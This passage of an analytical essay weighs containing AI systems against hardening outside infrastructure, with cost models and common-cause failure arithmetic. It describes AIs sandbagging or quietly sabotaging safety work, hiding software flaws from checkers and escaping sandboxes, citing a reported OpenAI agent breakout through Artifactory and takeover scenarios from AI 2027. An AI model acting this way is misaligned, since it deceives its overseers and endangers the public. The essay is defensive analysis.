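In his seventh essay, on controlling an AI's options, Carlsmith uses a distinction between trusted and untrusted labour from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues' work on AI control. He calls labour trusted if people can assume that whoever does it isn't secretly working against their safety efforts. Humans count as trusted, as do AIs too weak to scheme, such as GPT-4. A copy of the AI that people are trying to control is untrusted. A trusted reviewer may still not be competent enough to catch every flaw.

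The sequential strategy is difficult because the AIs most useful for hardening are the strongest ones, which are usually untrusted. An AI that hoped to attack a power grid later could leave flaws in the software it was repairing while doing the rest of the job well. Carlsmith calls a version of this "differential sabotage", in which an AI works hard at making AI more capable but quietly underperforms on anything that would help people control it.

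Some kinds of work are much easier to check than others. A person can test whether a flaw the AI reports is real, but if the AI reports that a program has no flaws left, there is nothing specific to test. The utility could secretly plant 20 flaws and see whether the AI reports them all. This would expose an AI that hides half of what it finds. But an AI that hides one flaw in 100, chosen at random, has about an 82% chance of reporting all 20 planted ones (0.99^20), and a single hidden flaw may be all an attacker needs.

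Formal proofs make some of this trust unnecessary, because a proof checker catches any code that breaks its specification, even if an untrusted AI wrote it. Carlsmith thinks AIs could greatly improve the world's computer security if they can verify enough code this way.

The checker cannot test whether the specification is good. Suppose a water utility asks an AI to write both a firewall and its specification. The specification requires the firewall to block every command that doesn't come from an approved device, and the AI proves that the firewall does this. But the specification leaves out who may approve a device, and the AI's code lets anyone do it. The proof is valid, but the plant is still open to attack. A person or a trusted AI therefore has to write the specification, or at least read it carefully. That takes less work than reading the code, but few people have the skill to do it.

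Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on one of Kokotajlo's posts (discussed below), argues that even proofs would fail against a superintelligence. It could offer people tools that looked mathematically sound but exploited a bug in the checker or a predictable mistake in human reasoning. A checker of a few hundred lines has little room for bugs, so human error seems the more serious danger. The sweet spot also doesn't require anyone to trust a superintelligence, because its AIs are by definition weaker.

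Carlsmith prefers to proceed in steps. People and trusted AIs check the work of a somewhat stronger AI and study it until they have good grounds to trust it. That AI then helps them check the next one. But each step takes time, and people have only the few months that open models lag behind closed ones.

### Buterin and AI 2027

The disagreement about time is sharpest in an exchange over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one ending, the fictional company OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that it wrongly believes is aligned. The superintelligence wins the trust of the company and the American government, and eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin replied that people could have built defences in time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) quotes Buterin's main arguments and answers them.

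Buterin's best argument is that it would be inconsistent to assume attackers build at the speed of superintelligence while defenders still work at the speed of today's governments. The scenario has the strongest AI covering forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030. If technology moves that fast, he argues, the second-strongest AI should be able to put germ sensors, air filters and disinfecting lamps into buildings by the same date. Buterin also expects superintelligence later than 2027, and says that more time strengthens the case for defence.

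Kokotajlo agrees that more time would help, and that a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack, including a biological one. The disagreement is over whether a friendly one would exist and how far behind the leading AI it would be. Kokotajlo expects AI progress to be so fast that a six-month lead would probably be decisive, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI, but thinks the extra work of making an AI safe would set a careful company back by more than that.

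Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, doubts that six months would matter so much. If an AI takeover needs factories, robots or other physical infrastructure that takes years to build, defenders who are six months behind still have time to catch up. Lukas Finnveden replies that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. If so, a second AI that was also misaligned would not help the defenders, however close behind it was.

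The estimates of speed therefore depend on what each side thinks is slow:

| | Buterin and Davidson | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| **What sets the pace?** | Physical construction, which limits attackers as well as defenders | AI research, where a small lead soon becomes a large one |
| **Is a six-month lag too long?** | Probably not, if a takeover takes years | Probably yes |
| **Who builds the defences?** | Rival AIs and the people who use them | By then, perhaps only the AI that people need defending against |

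Kokotajlo's strongest reply concerns the last row. If the leading company has merged with its rivals or driven them out of business, its own AI will be designing the defences. The AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences. It would be suspicious if the AI kept missing good ideas that the experts had found. Kokotajlo answers that experts already disagree about what AI companies should be doing, and companies that ignore their advice look mistaken rather than evil. A misaligned AI that neglected important defences could also seem to be making an honest mistake.

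Glasswing provides some evidence for both sides. A rival caught up within five months, so Buterin and Davidson can point out that one company did not keep the capability to itself, while Kokotajlo can answer that defenders did not use those months very quickly, even though patching software needs no factories. Buterin's argument assumes that AI will speed up defensive work as much as everything else. In 2026 AI has made it faster to find flaws, but people still do much of the checking and installing, partly because they have no good way yet to hand that work to an AI they don't trust.

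## How should effort be divided, and who pays?

Even if containment and hardening both help, somebody has to decide which gets the next dollar. People who study human extinction have the same problem with a wider range of dangers, from asteroids to engineered viruses. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg offer a simple way to compare the options in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020).

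### Layers that multiply

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A danger has to get past all three to cause extinction, so the chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of getting past prevention, then a 20% chance of getting past response, and then a 50% chance of getting past resilience. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%.

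Cutting any one of these probabilities by some proportion cuts the chance of extinction by the same proportion. The same cut in percentage points therefore matters more when the probability is smaller. Taking five points off the 10% halves the chance of extinction, but taking five points off the 50% lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders, for this reason, to ask which of the probabilities they can halve the most times.

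Each layer usually has some cheap improvements and then increasingly expensive ones. Once funders have made the cheap improvements in one layer, the next dollar does more good in another, so a large budget should be split among all three. This advice fails if the budget would run out before the first layer gets expensive, or if one layer is hopeless. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, almost nothing can keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Outside defences and sandboxes might each be similarly hopeless against a superintelligence.

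Containing an AI is mostly prevention, while hardening adds to prevention, response and resilience. At the water plant, a gateway prevents an intrusion, restoring the controller's program is a response, and running the pumps by hand provides resilience.

### Adding the AIs that nobody contains

Multiplying the layers isn't enough here, because an open-weight model may never face a sandbox, and sabotage inside a lab never meets the outside world's defences. The formula below adapts the layered model to allow for both. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

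Risk = *a*·*e*·*h* + *b*·*h* + *c*

- *a* is the threat from AIs that somebody contains, set at 1 as a yardstick.
- *e* is the chance that such an AI escapes, say 0.1.
- *h* is the chance that an attack on the outside world succeeds, say 0.2.
- *b* is the threat from AIs that nobody contains, say 0.3.
- *c* is harm that needs no escape, say 0.01.

The three terms are then 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01, which add up to 0.09. This total is a score for comparing plans, not a probability.

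| Change | Score if *b* = 0.3 | Score if *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Halve the chance of escape | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Halve the chance that an attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Make escape impossible | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Make outside attacks impossible | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If every dangerous AI is in a sandbox, halving *h* lowers the score as much as halving *e*, as in the original model. With uncontained AIs included, halving *h* lowers it four times as much, because hardening also works against those AIs. The general ratio is 1 + *b*/(*a*·*e*), so hardening becomes relatively more valuable as containment improves. If the chance of escape were only 0.01, halving *h* would lower the score 31 times as much as halving *e*, because better containment could remove little of the remaining risk.

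The more valuable halving may still be the worse use of money if it costs more. Suppose the first halving of *e* costs $1 million, the first halving of *h* costs $4 million, and each further halving of either costs twice as much as the one before. If *b* is zero, the first $3 million should go on halving *e* twice. The next $4 million could buy either a third halving of *e* or a first halving of *h*, with the same result. The budget should cover both only if it exceeds $7 million. If *b* is 0.3, hardening becomes worthwhile much sooner. Once $1 million has been spent on containment, another $2 million spent on it would lower the score by 0.005, while $4 million spent on hardening would lower it by 0.035, or 3.5 times as much per dollar.

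Nobody could halve the vulnerability of the world's infrastructure for $4 million. It also makes little sense to use one value of *h* for power grids, persuasion and germs, so it would be better to apply the formula to one harm at a time. For hacking, *b* is already large because of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3. For attacks that only the strongest unreleased models could carry out, *b* may be close to zero until open-weight models catch up. The best split therefore moves towards hardening as a capability spreads, but hardening takes longer, so spending on it has to start while *b* is still small.

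Some containment measures also lower *b*. If half of the uncontained threat came from stolen weights and labs could prevent the thefts, *b* would fall to 0.15 and the score to 0.06. A better sandbox that halved *e* would lower the score only to 0.08. On these numbers, a lab should spend its next dollar on guarding its weights.

### One flaw behind both barriers

The formula multiplies *e* by *h*, which is correct only if the two barriers fail independently. If containment has a 10% chance of failing and the outside defences have a 20% chance, the formula gives a 2% chance that both fail. When one flaw or event defeats several barriers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and even a fairly small shared cause changes the result a lot.

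Suppose a single flaw defeats both barriers in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, containment fails about 5.3% of the time and the outside defences about 15.8%, which keeps their overall failure rates at 10% and 20%. Both then fail independently in about 0.8% of all cases (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158). The chance that both fail is therefore about 5.8%, nearly three times the original 2%, although each barrier is as reliable as before.

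In the formula, the shared flaw raises the score from 0.09 to about 0.128. Repairing the flaw would lower the score to about 0.066, because it would strengthen both barriers and help against the AIs that nobody contains. Looking for shared flaws may therefore be a better use of money than improving either barrier separately.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the chance is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They didn't examine sandboxes or power grids, but two of their conditions could easily affect both: a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and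 people's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety.

They also suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. The same arithmetic supports this. If the first barrier fails 10% of the time, adding an independent barrier that fails 20% of the time leaves a 2% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but shares half of those failures with the first, leaves a 5.3% chance that both fail.

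Common software is the most obvious shared cause, because it can give systems with separate owners the same flaws. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, released an emergency update for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and that every version of the last decade had at least one. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took their websites offline that day.

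JFrog Artifactory, a product companies use to store and distribute software components, connects the two strategies more directly. OpenAI used it to supply its agents with approved software without letting them onto the internet, and it was one of the barriers that failed in July. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers elsewhere began exploiting an Artifactory flaw within days of its publication. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports a break-in at another organisation's copy. The same product was therefore part of both OpenAI's sandbox and other organisations' defences, though the flaws involved elsewhere may not be the ones OpenAI's agents found.

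AI guards could be a third shared cause. Suppose a lab uses a model to watch its agents, and a water utility uses the same model to look for intruders. An attack that the model fails to recognise at the lab will probably get past it at the plant too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how little extra copies of a model add when they make forecasts. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts *n* forecasters with correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

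*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

Ten copies are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a thousand copies would be worth fewer than 1.5.

Buying the two guards from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that the errors are similar because the models learned from much of the same internet text and their developers trained them in similar ways. But some of the correlation may come from the questions, since even independent forecasters will tend to get a question wrong if it misleads almost everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the definition of independence.

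Forecasting is also a different task from detecting intruders. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the results against the kind of failure that matters, rather than counting suppliers. For guards, this could mean giving both models the same simulated attacks and seeing whether they miss the same ones.

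People can also make the barriers depend on each other. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding a second guardian can make a system less reliable, because each guardian relies on the other. A guard who misses 10% of intruders alone might relax after getting a partner. If each guard then independently misses 40%, together they will miss 16%. Similarly, AI labs might expect utilities to defend themselves, while utilities count on the labs to contain dangerous AIs.

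### Who has a reason to pay?

A developer can strengthen containment without anyone else's agreement. Within days of discovering what its agents had done, OpenAI moved their work into stricter sandboxes, cut off outgoing connections and blocked Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. No one can order the rest of the world to secure its systems that way. In September, attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws even though patches had been available for weeks (Smith, 2026, *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*).

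But a developer that can pay may not have enough reason to, because most of the damage from an escape may fall on other people. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face had reported the July attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Suppose a $1 million sandbox would prevent $5 million of expected damage, but only a tenth of that damage would fall on the lab. Society as a whole would benefit from the sandbox, but the lab would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000.

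Hardening involves many owners, and much of it is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped to pay. The economist Hal Varian examined this problem for computer systems. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, separates three cases, using the walls of a city as an example:

| Case | What protects the city | Comparable case in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| **Total effort** | One wall, whose strength depends on everyone's combined work | Many people check the same open-source program |
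| **Weakest link** | One wall, which is only as good as its lowest point | Many offices share a network, and an intruder can enter through any of them |
| **Best shot** | Several walls, of which only the highest counts | Several teams write a patch, and everyone uses the best one |

When safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and everyone else free rides. Say two companies depend on the same program, which has a 40% chance of a serious failure. A failure would cost the first company $12 million and the second $9 million. Each $1 million spent on checking the program halves the chance of failure.

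The first million dollars lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, the second by 10 and the third by five. The second million is worth $1.2 million to the first company, so that company pays for the first two. The third would be worth $600,000 to the first company and $450,000 to the second, so neither pays for it, even though it would be worth $1.05 million to them together.

The shortfall grows as more people depend on the program. With ten companies like the second one, spending $5 million would be worthwhile, but the first company would still spend only $2 million. The best-shot case works the same way.

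In the weakest-link case, everyone's security depends on the owner who gains the least per dollar spent on it. The others have no reason to spend more than that owner does, because the weakest point would remain just as weak. Varian shows that such systems become less reliable as the number of owners grows, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive. If each owner has a 1% chance of neglecting security, a network of 100 owners has about a 63% chance of including at least one who does.

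These cases call for different laws. When efforts add up, Varian would fine whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. If the first company in the example had to pay the second company's $9 million loss, it would spend the third million on checking. This rule would also suit AI escapes, because the lab is usually in the best position to prevent one. But it requires someone to trace the attack to the lab, and in July Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI told it. The rule would also work poorly for volunteers who maintain free software, since they could stop maintaining it. It would make more sense to fine companies that sell products containing that software.

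In the weakest-link case, full liability doesn't work, because an owner who expects compensation for every loss has no reason to be careful. Varian would instead use a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. For water utilities, the standard might be that no pump controller connects directly to the internet. A poor town might need a grant to meet it.

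Varian also adds an attacker to the model. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, and winning is worth $10 to the defender and $5 to the attacker. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 40 cents, its ratio falls to 0.08 and the defender loses its advantage, unless AI also makes defence cheaper. Better tools for defenders are therefore worth funding even if owners are already spending a reasonable amount.

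### Who pays now?

AI companies pay for their own containment, while a much larger and less organised group pays for hardening. This is a clear problem in open-source software, for example. A small number of volunteers maintain the programming language PHP in their free time, according to Quintin (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Quintin, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks corporations should contribute money and staff.

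Some have begun to. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five large industry projects announced within about two months. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to one of them, Lightwell, which concentrates on the open-source software that Red Hat's business customers use. Another, Athena, had handled more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches by late June, according to *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026). Athena aims to remove duplicate reports and group the rest into batches, so that maintainers can handle them more easily.

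Charitable funding is much smaller. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, 0.25% of the money behind Lightwell. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes a programme that began in May 2026 and uses grants to place security engineers in projects such as PHP, Rust and the Linux kernel. This difference fits Varian's model, in which the party with the most to gain pays. Software that matters to millions of people but to no particular large company is likely to get less funding.

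Companies also create work for maintainers when they search for flaws without helping to fix them. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, told Poireault that they were getting roughly 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, which leads Athena, said that even banks, which have plenty of money, have found flaws they aren't equipped to fix.

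A company that runs an AI search for bugs can also pay to check the results. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The maintainers have far less to read, though they still have to deal with the 99 reports.

Governments are the obvious funders of work that no company has enough reason to do. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The White House said the programme would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests little or no new money. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic is giving defenders of industrial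 systems access to Claude through a programme with 11 security firms. That is useful, but an AI company's goodwill is an unreliable basis for protecting a power grid.

### Defences that pay for themselves

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Much of world hardening qualifies, because criminals and hostile states already attack the targets an AI might attack. Suppose a water utility has a 5% chance each year of a human attack that would cost it $1 million, and a $20,000-a-year gateway would halve that chance. The gateway would save an average of $25,000 a year, $5,000 more than its price, so it is worth buying even if no AI attacks the plant.

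Containment also has some everyday benefits. Protecting weights keeps a company's most valuable product from thieves, and narrow permissions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. These benefits go mainly to the developer, which can be expected to pay for the measures that provide them. Developers will be less willing to adopt stricter measures that slow research or make a product less useful, so liability or regulation matters most for those.

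For hardening, public money should likewise go first to work that the owners of the systems would not pay for themselves. A large bank can buy its own gateway and has good reason to, but a small town may need help with one. No company earns anything from a reserve of medical equipment that may sit unused for decades. Some defences would help only against an AI, such as the emergency switches for energy infrastructure that Gruetzemacher suggests. The threat from human criminals doesn't justify spending on these, so governments would have to pay for or require them before anyone knew whether they were necessary.
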